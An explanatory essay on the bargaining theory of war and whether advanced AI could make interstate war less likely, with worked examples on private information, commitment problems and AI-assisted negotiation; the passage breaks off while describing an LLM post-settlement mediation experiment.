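# Whether advanced AI would make war between states less likely by making bargains easier

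## Why states fight when a deal would cost both less

The bargaining theory of war is the leading account in international relations of why states go to war. It treats a war as a failed negotiation. Fighting kills people and destroys property, so two states in a dispute could nearly always do better by agreeing at the outset on terms close to those the war would have produced. Theorists therefore ask less about what states want from a war than about what kept them from settling. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, date the approach to the mid-1990s. In widely used textbooks, it has since replaced the older view that a state fights because victory is worth the losses.

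Suppose two states, A and B, both claim a border province. Advanced AI might help their governments judge each other's strength, find terms, detect cheating and commit to what they sign, and any of these could improve the chance of a settlement. But AI might also let A fight with drones instead of soldiers, or give it a sudden military lead, which could make A or B more willing to fight. Whether war becomes less likely depends on the relative size of these effects, and comparing them requires a model that includes both.

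### The range of deals that beat war

Most of the literature builds on a model from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995). Two states, A and B, dispute a province worth 1 to each of them. Let x be A's share, leaving 1 − x for B. If they fight, A wins the whole province with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b, in the same units as the value of the province.

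On average, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any share above p − a to fighting. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 1 − p − b, which means A's share must be below p + b. Both states therefore prefer any split that gives A between p − a and p + b to war. These splits make up the bargaining range, and its width is a + b, the total cost of the war.

Suppose A would win a war over the province with probability 0.6, and that fighting would cost A 0.10 and B 0.15 of the province's value. War is then worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B, and fighting destroys the other 0.25. Both do better than war under any deal that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75 of the province. If A gets 0.62, for example, A is better off by 0.12 and B by 0.13.

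A military advantage moves this range without shrinking it. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, and both sides knew it, the range would run from 0.70 to 0.95. B would have to give up more, but the two would still save a combined 0.25 by not fighting. Lake and Wan make the general point that power affects who gets the better terms but not the probability of war.

The costs a and b are relative to the stakes. If the province doubled in value while the expected deaths and spending stayed the same, a and b would each halve, and the range would narrow to between 0.55 and 0.675.

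War is puzzling in this model because both sides would do better to accept the same result without fighting, and both could know this beforehand. Fearon used this point against several familiar explanations. Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, explains why nothing stops A from attacking, but not why A and B pass up a split at 0.62. Nor is it enough that A expects to gain more from war than it will lose, since A could gain even more from a deal. Fear of a rising rival is also an incomplete explanation, because the rival does not want to be attacked while it is weak and so has a strong reason to offer its neighbour concessions.

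### What gets in the way

Fearon found three explanations for why states fight when a deal would leave both better off: private information that states have a motive to misrepresent, commitment problems, and prizes that cannot be divided.

Private information is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve and its rival does not. Resolve is how much a state will suffer rather than concede. A rival's ignorance can cause war only if the state also has a reason to misrepresent what it knows. If A asks how much B would suffer from fighting, B does best to give whatever answer makes A demand least, so A has no reason to believe it. Fearon proves that, in a simple version of the game, talk changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war if B can say anything without penalty. A has to guess how much to demand, and its best guess will often carry some risk of war.

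Fearon's main example is July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia could not accept Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. German leaders largely discounted such warnings because Russia had reason to issue them whether or not it meant to fight. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

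States also have reasons to hide strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had a much better intelligence service and had based its plan of attack on what that service learned. If the Russians had known this, they might have offered more over Korea and Manchuria. But they had no reason to take Japan's word for the quality of its army, and Japan would have reduced its chance of winning by revealing its plan.

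A deal can also fail because one side will later have reason to break it and nothing will stop that side from doing so. This is a commitment problem, and it can arise even when A and B know everything about each other. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to.

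Surprise can put the two states in the same position. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.75 if A strikes first and falls to 0.45 if B does. After the costs of war, a surprise attack is worth 0.65 to A, so A will keep the peace only if its share is at least 0.65. A surprise attack is worth 0.40 to B, so B will keep the peace only if A's share is at most 0.60. No split meets both conditions. Both states would still prefer giving A a share of 0.62 to a war without surprise, which would be worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B, but neither can trust the other to keep that deal because each would gain by attacking first.

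Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war on their own. Even in 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, he finds none of them reasoning that war was inevitable however the diplomatic dispute ended. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make other obstacles to agreement worse.

Commitment can also fail when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon notes, however, that if the parties can hand over land in pieces small enough that each changes the military odds only slightly, they can keep adjusting the terms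 and need not fight. The commitment failure that matters most for AI is the one that leads to preventive war, which a state starts now because it fears its rival will be stronger later.

The remaining explanation is that some prizes cannot be divided. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a quarrel over which prince would take the throne of Spain, which they could not split. Fearon accepted that indivisible prizes could lead to war but doubted that this mattered much. States can link one issue to another, take turns, or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. Many prizes can also be divided once the parties say why they want them. Johnson (2026), in *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?*, gives the example of the Sinai, which Israel held and Egypt wanted back. Egypt cared about sovereignty and the approaches to the Suez Canal, while Israel wanted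 a buffer against invasion. The Camp David Accords returned the land to Egypt and put multinational peacekeepers on it.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate explanation. Suppose the province cannot be split. War is then a lottery in which A has a 0.6 chance of winning the whole province, and the two sides lose 0.25 between them by fighting. But A and B could draw lots at the same odds instead. The draw is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B, while war is worth 0.50 and 0.25, so both prefer the draw. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result. If B loses the draw, it holds nothing but still has its army, and war would still be worth 0.25 to it. Powell compares this to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. He concludes that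 there are two basic explanations of war between rational states, information and commitment.

The argument seems right if the parties care only about who ends up with the province. But some of the scholars Powell answers study sacred places, and a people who thought it shameful to stake a shrine on a draw would not value the draw at 0.40. Better enforcement would not change that, because the objection comes from what they want.

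Powell also thought that researchers had relied too heavily on information to explain war. After a few years of fighting, both sides in a civil war usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well, yet many such wars continue. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. A lack of information also poorly explains the approach to the Second World War. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made concessions during that time. It became more willing to fight as his aims became clearer. Days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's demands in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Better intelligence might have led Britain to that conclusion sooner, but it would not have produced a deal.

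### Friction and the cost of fighting

Bargaining friction is anything that stops two states from reaching or keeping a settlement both would prefer to war, such as uncertainty about the other side's willingness to fight or a promise that nobody can enforce. The cost of fighting determines how wide the range of such settlements is, so it is separate from friction, which determines whether the states can agree on one and keep to it.

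A wide range of acceptable deals therefore doesn't guarantee peace. In the surprise-attack case above, avoiding war would have saved A and B the same 0.25 as before, but they could not avoid it. Conversely, two states with no obstacles to bargaining would settle even if war cost them only 0.01 in total, because some split within that narrow range would suit both.

In practice the two interact. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. The table shows the room for a deal with the costs of war at their original level and at half that level.

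| Beliefs about A's chance of winning | Costs of war (A, B) | Least A will take | Most B will let A have | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 0.6 | 0.10, 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Both say 0.6 | 0.05, 0.075 | 0.55 | 0.675 | 0.125 |
| A says 0.7, B says 0.5 | 0.10, 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| A says 0.7, B says 0.5 | 0.05, 0.075 | 0.65 | 0.575 | None |

The disagreement and the cheaper war close the range only when combined. A technology that makes fighting cheaper can therefore matter a lot, even though cheap fighting never causes a war in the bare model.

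AI could change most of the quantities in the table, and Lindsay (2024) goes through them in *The More Dismal Science*. Better weapons and planning raise p for whoever has them, and a rival that can see the change should concede more. But many military uses of AI depend on stealth and surprise, so the owner may have to keep them secret, and then A's and B's estimates of p diverge. Machines that replace soldiers lower the cost of war for the side that uses them, and if both sides use them, the bargaining range shrinks. But AI also raises the cost of war by making destruction easier, and in Ukraine both armies have used drones in a long war of attrition. AI may even raise the stakes by making places that produce advanced chips, such as Taiwan, more worth fighting over. Lindsay thinks the overall effect is indeterminate, but his list shows that the cost of war and the friction in bargaining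 can change independently, even in opposite directions.

Even a full account of friction would not let us predict which disputes end in war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in fighting is much like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon himself grants that anarchy and private information are always present in world politics, so neither can explain why war breaks out in some years and not others. The theory can still identify factors that affect the odds of war, such as the size of a power shift.

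### What the model assumes and leaves out

The model treats each state as a single rational decision-maker who suffers the losses that war brings. Its conclusions depend heavily on both assumptions. A leader who stays in office by fighting, while others die, may gain from a war that harms the country. Fearon thought this kind of cause was very important in practice, but he set it aside to see what other causes remained.

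He also assumed that states are not risk-seeking. A ruler who preferred an even chance of all or nothing to a certain half might reject every fixed split. Powell showed that this assumption is unnecessary, because even that ruler would prefer a lottery with the same odds as war but without the losses from fighting.

Rationality is the harder assumption to defend, and Lake and Wan call doubts about it the theory's major challenge. Strictly rational states with the same evidence should reach the same estimate of p, so any disagreement between them must come from secrets. But war is complicated, and real general staffs can look at the same armies and reach different conclusions. Fearon suspected that this happens a lot. If secrets were the main source of disagreement, a government that saw its rival stand firm should sometimes have concluded that the rival was stronger than it had thought and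 its own chance of victory lower. He knew of no clear case of this. That gives some reason to hope AI could help, since better analysis might correct a mistaken estimate of p without either side revealing a secret.

Peace also has costs, which the simple model sets at zero. A and B may have to keep large armies for decades to guard whatever split they agree on. Powell points out that a state may choose to fight if deterring its rival over the long run would cost more than it expects eliminating the threat to cost. If guarding the border would cost A and B more than 0.25 between them, and a war would end the need for guards, an armed peace wastes more than the war does. Disarming would save them the money, but it would require them to trust each other.

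Some critics object to more than the model's details. Johnson cites the political scientist John Garofano, who argues that the model does not explain how the Vietnam War escalated, even though Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, believed he was applying it.

### Three kinds of AI tool

Researchers were asking how AI might help with such problems well before current systems existed. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) sorts the abilities that cooperation needs into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. For war between states, it is simpler to sort AI tools by the obstacle to a deal that they would reduce, into tools for information processing, verification and commitment.

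Information-processing systems estimate strength and resolve, predict how a rival will respond, or search for terms. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* includes automated negotiation, in which each party has an AI bargain for it and a neutral system helps them find agreements. Such a tool could bring A's estimate of 0.7 and B's estimate of 0.5 closer together, or find a deal like the Sinai one that two delegations had missed.

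Verification means checking whether a state is doing what it agreed to do. Forethought describes trusted AI intermediaries that could inspect highly sensitive material but would be unable to pass it to the other side.

Unlike verification, commitment tools would change what a state gains by breaking its word. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explains that verification makes each party more confident that the other is cooperating but leaves the payoffs unchanged. In the earlier example of surprise attack, A held 0.62 of the province and B held 0.38. An attack was worth 0.65 to A and 0.40 to B, so A would gain 0.03 by attacking and B would gain 0.02. A monitor that only reported attacks would leave those gains in place, but a mechanism that reliably took 0.04 from whichever side struck first would make attacking worse than peace for both.

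*Freeing Thucydides*, a forum post that its author labels speculative, imagines AI as the enforcer that states have always lacked, a system that controls weapons and is strongly guaranteed to follow agreed rules indefinitely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a narrower promise. Its formal model reverses Fearon's work on threats, so that a state close to an overwhelming lead in AI tries to convince its rival that it would not use the lead against the rival's sovereignty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* ranks credible commitments of this sort as the single biggest way to reduce the risk of a war over AI, but calls them very difficult to make. Its author is less sure about openness, because a state that learns how far ahead its rival is may become more frightened.

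Better AI will not automatically provide any of these tools. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that, in bargaining generally, when talks fail because the parties have reason to keep information private, general advances in AI may not solve the problem by default. Even if A and B both negotiate through highly capable AI systems, B still gets a better deal when A overestimates B's resolve, so B's system, acting for B, has reason not to correct A.

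## What AI could reveal about strength and resolve

A can study B from outside as well as listen to its negotiators, and AI could help it draw conclusions from satellite images, budgets, speeches and past crises. If A learned exactly how much B would concede before fighting, it could ask for slightly less and get it without a war. The outcome depends largely on how close AI can bring A to knowing that limit, and on what B does in the meantime.

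### Why A risks a war it could avoid

In the province example, A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost A an amount a. Both states know p and a, but only B knows its own cost of fighting, b, which is low if B has a lot of resolve. A knows only that b is equally likely to lie anywhere between m − w and m + w, so A's best guess is m, which could be wrong by at most w. A makes a single demand, for a share x of the province, and B either accepts or fights.

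B gets 1 − x if it accepts and 1 − p − b if it fights, so it accepts whenever b is at least x − p. The probability of this is (m + w − x + p)/(2w), and A's average result is

(p − a) + (x − p + a) × (m + w − x + p)/(2w).

The first part is what A gets from war. The rest is the extra A gets from a deal, multiplied by the chance of a deal. Raising x increases the extra but reduces the chance. The terms x − p + a and m + w − x + p always add up to the same total, so their product is largest when they are equal. A's best demand is therefore

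x = p + (m + w − a)/2.

B fights if its cost is below x − p, which makes the chance of war

3/4 − (m + a)/(4w).

If this is negative, the chance of war is zero, because A does best to demand p + m − w, which B would accept whatever its cost of fighting.

Let p be 0.6, a be 0.10 and m be 0.15, as before, and let w be 0.15, so that B's cost could be anything from 0 to 0.30. If A demands 0.70, there is a one-third chance that B's cost is below 0.10 and B fights. A could guarantee peace by demanding 0.60, but demanding 0.70 gives it a two-thirds chance of getting 0.70 and a one-third chance of a war worth 0.50, for an average of 0.633. A knowingly risks war because the higher demand is worth slightly more on average. Slantchev and Tarar call this the risk-return trade-off in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* and count it among the most widely accepted rationalist explanations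 for war.

If AI improves A's estimate so that w falls to 0.10, A lowers its demand to 0.675 and the chance of war falls from 1/3 to 1/8. Once w falls to about 0.083, A no longer gains by making a demand that risks war.

| What A knows about B's cost | A's demand | Chance of war | A's average result | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.30 | 0.70 | 1/3 | 0.633 | 0.317 |
| Between 0.05 and 0.25 | 0.675 | 1/8 | 0.653 | 0.327 |
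| Between 0.067 and 0.233 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Between 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Exactly 0.15 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The last column matters for whether B would cooperate. At first B gains as A learns more, because the risk of war falls. After that, anything more A learns helps it push B closer to its limit. On average, then, B would like A to know just enough to avoid a war. If B has little resolve, it has more to lose from A learning the truth than the averages suggest. With a cost of 0.30, B keeps 0.30 of the province in the first row, where A is guessing, but only 0.10 when A knows the truth.

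### What satellites did, and what simulations might do

In the hopeful argument, AI gives each of two governments, A and B, a more accurate estimate of strength and resolve. Because both estimates are closer to the truth, they are also closer to each other, so A demands something that B is willing to give. The argument also depends on nothing else changing in response, which means that B does not find new ways to hide and A does not use what it learns to plan a better attack.

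Reconnaissance satellites are the nearest thing to a historical test. The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke combined data on which countries had such satellites with data on militarized disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. They reported in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that countries with the satellites were less likely to be attacked in a major dispute. This held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

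Early and Gartzke think the main reason is the loss of surprise. Most spying stops working once the target discovers it, but a satellite keeps working because hiding an army from it is hard, and blocking it without starting a war is even harder. An attacker therefore knows its victim will see the troops gathering. In the earlier example of surprise attack, striking first raised A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.75, which left no split that both sides would keep. If satellites remove most of that advantage, such a split exists again.

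This is encouraging, but it supports only part of the argument about AI. The countries that built satellites were mostly major powers, which others had many reasons not to attack, and statistical controls may not remove all of that difference. The finding also covers only attacks on countries that own satellites, and those countries could be just as willing to start wars themselves. Most importantly, Early and Gartzke's explanation is that satellites give warning of an attack, which is different from revealing what terms would stop it.

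In early 2022, as Russian troops massed near Ukraine, Early and Gartzke argued in Good Authority, a political science publication, that satellites had deprived Russia of surprise and that the size of the invasion it would now need might make Vladimir Putin hesitate. They also warned that satellites show the "what" of international affairs but are poor evidence of the "why". Analysts could see the build-up but were still unsure of Putin's motives. Russia invaded within weeks. The case does not refute a finding about averages, but it shows that a war can begin when there is very little doubt about where the armies are.

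The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection, that crises escalate mostly because rivals misread each other's signals, intentions or limits. She hopes that artificial general intelligence, by which she means AI that can reason and plan across many fields, could reduce these errors through shared simulation. Before imposing a blockade, for example, a government could use such a system to estimate how its rival would interpret the move, how it would affect politics at home and whether allied militias might widen the conflict. If the rival had similar forecasts, both would start from roughly the same expectations.

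Kreps proposes separate simulation platforms, built by governments, companies or coalitions of the two, that follow common rules for stress tests, input assumptions and the format of results. She considers a single system under the United Nations implausible. Governments would join voluntarily and keep their own systems private. She thinks even partial agreement about the likely consequences of a move would help, and that aligning forecasts is becoming more important than aligning intentions. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that such a simulation can predict how a real government behaves in a crisis.

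### Resolve is harder to observe than strength

Strength can be observed in barracks, ships and factories, but resolve depends on what leaders value, what their supporters will tolerate and how they will feel after the first week of casualties. Leaders may not know these things themselves. Models in the literature usually assume that B knows its own b exactly, but a real B may be guessing too, and surveillance of B cannot uncover knowledge that B lacks.

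AI might still narrow the guess by finding patterns in how governments have behaved, as Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance*. Marwala points out that even the strongest statistical models leave much conflict behaviour unexplained, partly because the causes of war interact. For example, trade may reduce conflict between one pair of countries and worsen it between another. AI can detect such interactions, whereas simpler methods assume linear relationships. But the article gives no figures for how much forecasts improve, and a forecast that two countries are at high risk of war does not show what either would accept.

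Better data would also not remove one limit on prediction. *War Is in the Error Term* explains that an analyst can use uncertainty to predict which crises will end in fighting only by knowing more than the governments involved. If A had a system that could predict that B would refuse a demand for 0.70, A would demand less, so the remaining wars would be the ones the system could not foresee.

AI also gives states something new to be uncertain about. A can estimate the size of B's data centres from satellite images, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that it is far harder to tell which algorithms B runs there and what its systems can do. This is harder still if developers keep their best models for internal use, although a spy inside B's leading project would help a great deal. Kreps similarly contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which rivals could count. Much of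 what matters in AI is in data, code and private computing clusters. So although AI makes B's army easier to assess, that army may become a smaller part of what A needs to know.

Kreps proposes that governments disclose some of this by publishing test results, measures of computing power and descriptions of models. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that discloses may lose out to one that does not. She also thinks the long period of ambiguity before general AI arrives is the most dangerous, so she favours moving through it quickly. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors will neglect safety and security. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure will also make transparency less likely. That seems a serious problem for Kreps's plan, which needs both speed and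 openness.

### States that want to be hard to read

Fearon's account starts with states that already have secrets, while *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with none. Each state invests in its military before they bargain, and the outcome of any war depends on those investments. Across a large class of models, Meirowitz and Sartori find that the states have reason to keep each other uncertain about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

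Suppose state A could count on state B having a strong army, and always made the generous offer that a strong B would require. B could then secretly build a weak army, save the money and collect the same offer. But if A expected a weak army and offered little, B would do better with a strong one. Neither expectation can last, so B has to be unpredictable, and A will sometimes offer a strong B too little.

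In this case, B creates the uncertainty on purpose. If AI lets A see through one kind of secrecy, B has a reason to invest in another. This strategy may stop working at some point, since Meirowitz and Sartori also find that peace follows if states can reveal their military capabilities perfectly. But perfect knowledge is hard for any intelligence system to achieve, especially when the other side is working against it.

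Strong states sometimes welcome inspection, because proof of their strength can get them better terms. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, had refused earlier demands to surrender and suspected another bluff, so he asked to see the army for himself. A Confederate general took him along the lines, and after counting the guns, Wilder surrendered without a battle.

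In *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, Lindsey uses this case to show that armies can often prove their strength easily, and explains why they may choose not to. Wilder could do little with what he saw, but a rival with more options could use the same information to prepare. Suppose B has a plan of attack that would win the war with probability 0.8 if A does not expect it and 0.5 if A does. If B reveals the plan and A prepares for it, war would be worth 0.35 to B, and splitting the savings from peace equally would give B 0.475 of the province. If B keeps quiet and catches A unprepared, war is worth 0.65 to B. Even if there is an even chance that A has guessed the plan, war is worth 0.50 to B, which is still more than it would get by revealing the plan and settling. B has trustworthy evidence of its strength, but prefers fighting to revealing it.

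Weak states can gain from secrecy in the same way. In 1943 the Allies planned to invade Sicily, a target Winston Churchill thought was obvious to everyone. They still persuaded German commanders that a large army in the eastern Mediterranean might attack Greece, and Germany moved forces away from Sicily. A state can also deceive by appearing to do nothing. Before China intervened in Korea in 1950, American officials saw few preparations for intervention and judged the risk negligible.

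AI can also help states hide their forces and deceive their rivals. A RAND report by Zachary Burdette and colleagues, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), lists hiding versus finding as one of the four and advises the American military to look for ways to use AI in deception. In the collection that includes Kreps's chapter, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not enable a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, which could use decoys, randomise its movements and disconnect its computers from outside networks. This is reassuring about nuclear war, but the same methods would make it harder for AI to estimate strength accurately, and the argument that AI will make bargains easier depends on accurate estimates.

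### Whether the two sides would agree

Even if AI improves both governments' estimates, those estimates can prevent a war only if they agree closely enough. Scholars have long argued about why they disagree. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually start when two countries have conflicting views of their bargaining power, which political scientists call mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argued that mutual optimism should not cause war between rational states.

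They explain this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll one die and see only their own number. They can then bet on who rolled higher, but either can call off the bet, and both pay a small fee if they play. Alice rolls a 4 and thinks she is more likely to win than lose. But Bob would not bet on a 3 or less, so if he agrees to play, the best she can hope for is a tie. She should therefore bet only on a 5 or 6. Bob will reason in the same way, which makes a 5 a bad bet as well. That leaves only the 6, but if both players bet only on a 6, they are sure to tie and lose the fee, so neither should ever play. Similarly, a government that sees its rival is willing to fight should conclude that the rival is stronger than it had thought, or that its own side is weaker.

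Slantchev and Tarar reply that this result comes from the rules of the game. Alice can stop the bet on her own, and in Fey and Ramsay's model either state can likewise impose a settlement on a rival that would rather fight. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, B can reject whatever A offers, and war happens exactly when both are optimistic, meaning that A thinks B is probably weak and B knows it is strong. Fey and Ramsay chose their rules to separate optimism from other causes of war, and they did not deny that private information matters. But Slantchev and Tarar's model seems better for an actual crisis, because a real government cannot make its rival accept peace.

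AI may help more when states disagree for reasons other than secrets. Lindsey describes a model by Alastair Smith and Allan Stam in which two states have no secrets but still disagree about who would win, because they hold different theories of how military capabilities affect the outcome of a war.

But each government would probably build its own system, using its own data and military doctrine. If A's system gave A a 0.7 chance of winning and B's system gave A a 0.5 chance, the two governments would disagree as much as they did without AI, and might be more confident in their estimates. Marwala similarly warns about models that fit the past too closely and about false confidence in forecasts that officials cannot question.

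Kreps's common rules would address the problem directly. They might help even if the shared forecast were wrong. If both states believed that A would win with probability 0.8, when the true figure was 0.6, they could still settle, because they would agree on the range of acceptable deals. If both governments underestimated the losses from war, the error would be more dangerous, because they would have less reason to avoid fighting. Kreps acknowledges that shared systems could compound flawed assumptions, particularly if governments treat the results as neutral truth. If the simulation needs a figure for B's resolve, the obvious source is B, which still wants A to think its resolve is high. Getting honest inputs is a job for a trusted intermediary, and so falls under mediation.

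Even if two states have identical estimates, they may not reach a bargain, because each may not know that the other shares its estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls something mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. For example, each student in a class may know that their teacher will be late but think that nobody else does. Once one of them announces it to the class, they all know that the others know.

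A state's mistake about its rival's forecast can lead to war even when the two forecasts agree. Suppose A's and B's systems both give A a 0.6 chance of winning, but A wrongly believes that B's system gave 0.7. A knows that fighting would cost B the equivalent of 0.15 of the disputed province. A therefore expects B to concede up to 0.85 of the province, but B will concede only 0.75. If A demands 0.80, B fights. Either state could have prevented the war by showing the other its forecast in a way the other would believe.

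### When learning more makes war likelier

In the model with the table, AI narrows A's uncertainty evenly from both sides. A tool that is usually right but sometimes wrong can instead raise the risk of war. In a simple version of Slantchev and Tarar's model, B's chance of winning is 0.5 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and only B knows which. With the usual costs of 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B, a strong B will accept 0.35 of the province and a weak B will accept 0.15. If A thinks the two are equally likely, its best offer is 0.35, which B accepts whether it is strong or weak, so there is no risk of war.

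Now A has an AI system that correctly identifies whether B's army is strong or weak 80 percent of the time. When the system reports a weak army, A offers 0.15, because that offer is now worth 0.76 to A on average, compared with 0.65 for the safe offer. But one in five of these reports is wrong, and then a strong B fights. Since the system reports weakness half the time, the chance of war rises from zero to one in ten. A perfect system would bring it back to zero. A would still prefer the imperfect system to none, because A's average result rises from 0.65 to 0.705.

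A state may also use AI to learn about itself. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa 2026) models a state that can pay to discover its own strength, for example through secret exercises or weapons tests, before its rival makes an offer. The rival cannot see whether the state has done this. We can apply the model to the province, keeping the same costs of war and letting B's chance of winning lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.55. If learning its strength costs B more than 0.0375 of the province's value, B does not do so, neither state knows B's strength, and they settle. If learning costs less than about 0.004, B always learns, and the chance of war is one in six.

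The danger is greatest in between, where B learns only some of the time and A has to make an offer without knowing whether B has learned. As learning becomes more expensive, B does it less often, which lowers the chance of war, but A also offers less, which raises it by more. The chance of war reaches almost 3/8 just before learning becomes too expensive to be worthwhile. So if AI made secret military testing a little cheaper, A and B could go from the safest situation to the most dangerous one. But when uncertainty is large compared with the costs of war, Gibilisco and colleagues find that private learning can prevent some wars, because a state that discovers it is weak may accept an offer it would otherwise have refused.

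In this example there would be no war if both states saw the test results. The early history of cannon fits this distinction between private and shared knowledge. Gibilisco and colleagues cite Tchaouchev (2025), who finds that uncertainty about how effective cannon were at first fuelled conflict in the fifteenth century. Later battlefield demonstrations brought states' beliefs into agreement, and conflict declined.

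Knowing about an enemy's weakness can make war more likely if revealing it would let the enemy fix it. Suppose A's AI finds a gap in B's defences that raises A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9. War is now worth 0.80 to A. B, unaware of the gap, will concede at most 0.75. A could prove its advantage by telling B about the gap, but then B would close it. A therefore has a reason to attack while the gap is still there. Early and Gartzke make this point about traditional spies in an article for the Lowy Institute. They contrast spies with satellites, whose benefits to an attacker are obvious to everyone and hard to undo, and expect such visible advantages to lead mostly to concessions. The AI tools to worry about are therefore those that find weaknesses the other state could fix if it knew about them.

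States have used satellites to seek military advantage as well as reassurance. In *Hunting the Red Bear* (2024), Aaron Bateman uses newly declassified documents to show that the United States used reconnaissance satellites to seek an advantage over the Soviet Union in the late Cold War. The Space Policy Institute (2024), where Bateman is a professor, adds that the article covers the role of reconnaissance in America's shift towards more flexible conventional and nuclear targeting. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Gartzke and Early described how satellite images helped Ukrainian soldiers prepare defences and take the initiative. Such images could also help an attacker.

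An AI system shared by two rivals may do more good by revealing only part of what it knows about their weaknesses than by telling both everything at once. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, examine games in which whatever one player gains the other loses. In one of them, a defender and an attacker each search one of two places for treasure, and split it if both find it. Without advice, each gets half of the treasure on average. If an AI tells only the defender where it is, the defender gets three-quarters. If it tells both, each gets half again. A crisis between A and B is not such a game, because both lose by fighting, but the choice of where to attack and where to defend comes close to one. In another of their games, revealing everything does not help the defender, but revealing part of it does, without helping the attacker.

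## How AI could help negotiators find agreements

Negotiators miss good deals because nobody thinks of terms that would suit both sides, or because each side hides what it wants so that the other can't take advantage of it. AI can clearly help with finding terms, since a computer can compare thousands of possible packages much faster than two delegations can. It is much less clear that AI can make governments honest, because a government that would lie to a human mediator may have just as much reason to lie to an artificial one.

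### Trading one issue for another

Suppose states A and B dispute a river and a mountain ridge, which together are worth 1 to each state. A is short of water, so it values the river at 0.7 and the ridge at 0.3. B fears invasion, so it values the ridge at 0.7 and the river at 0.3. If they divide both in half, each state gets 0.5. If A takes the river and B takes the ridge, each gets 0.7.

If the odds and costs were the same as before and the winner took everything, war would be worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B. Dividing both in half would leave A no better off than fighting, but the trade gives it a good reason to settle.

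A trade can prevent a war even when the two states disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts A's chance at 0.45, A expects 0.65 from war and B expects 0.40. These add up to more than 1, so no deal that gives each state the same share of the river as of the ridge can satisfy both, but the trade still does.

The trade is easy to see with two issues, but ten issues with three options each allow 59,049 possible packages. People miss good terms even in simple cases. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites a review of 32 studies in which one agreement in five left out something that both parties wanted. But searching through packages helps only if one of them is a better deal. If A and B both cared mostly about the ridge, they would have little to trade.

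### An AI mediator that arrives after the deal

Yang and Nyarko's own experiment is the best evidence so far that a language model can find improvements that people miss. In January 2026 they recruited American adults online and paired them to negotiate the sale of a web domain by text chat. One played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the other played a small-business owner who wanted it. The main analysis covers the 319 people, out of 344, who reached a deal and rated it afterwards.

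In the control group, each pair's first deal was final. In the other group, the language model GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately after the deal and invited them to share what they had kept from the other side. The model could see the deal and the chat, but not the confidential instructions for either role. It then used both interviews to write a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both people accepted it. The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed this procedure in 1985 and called it a post-settlement settlement.

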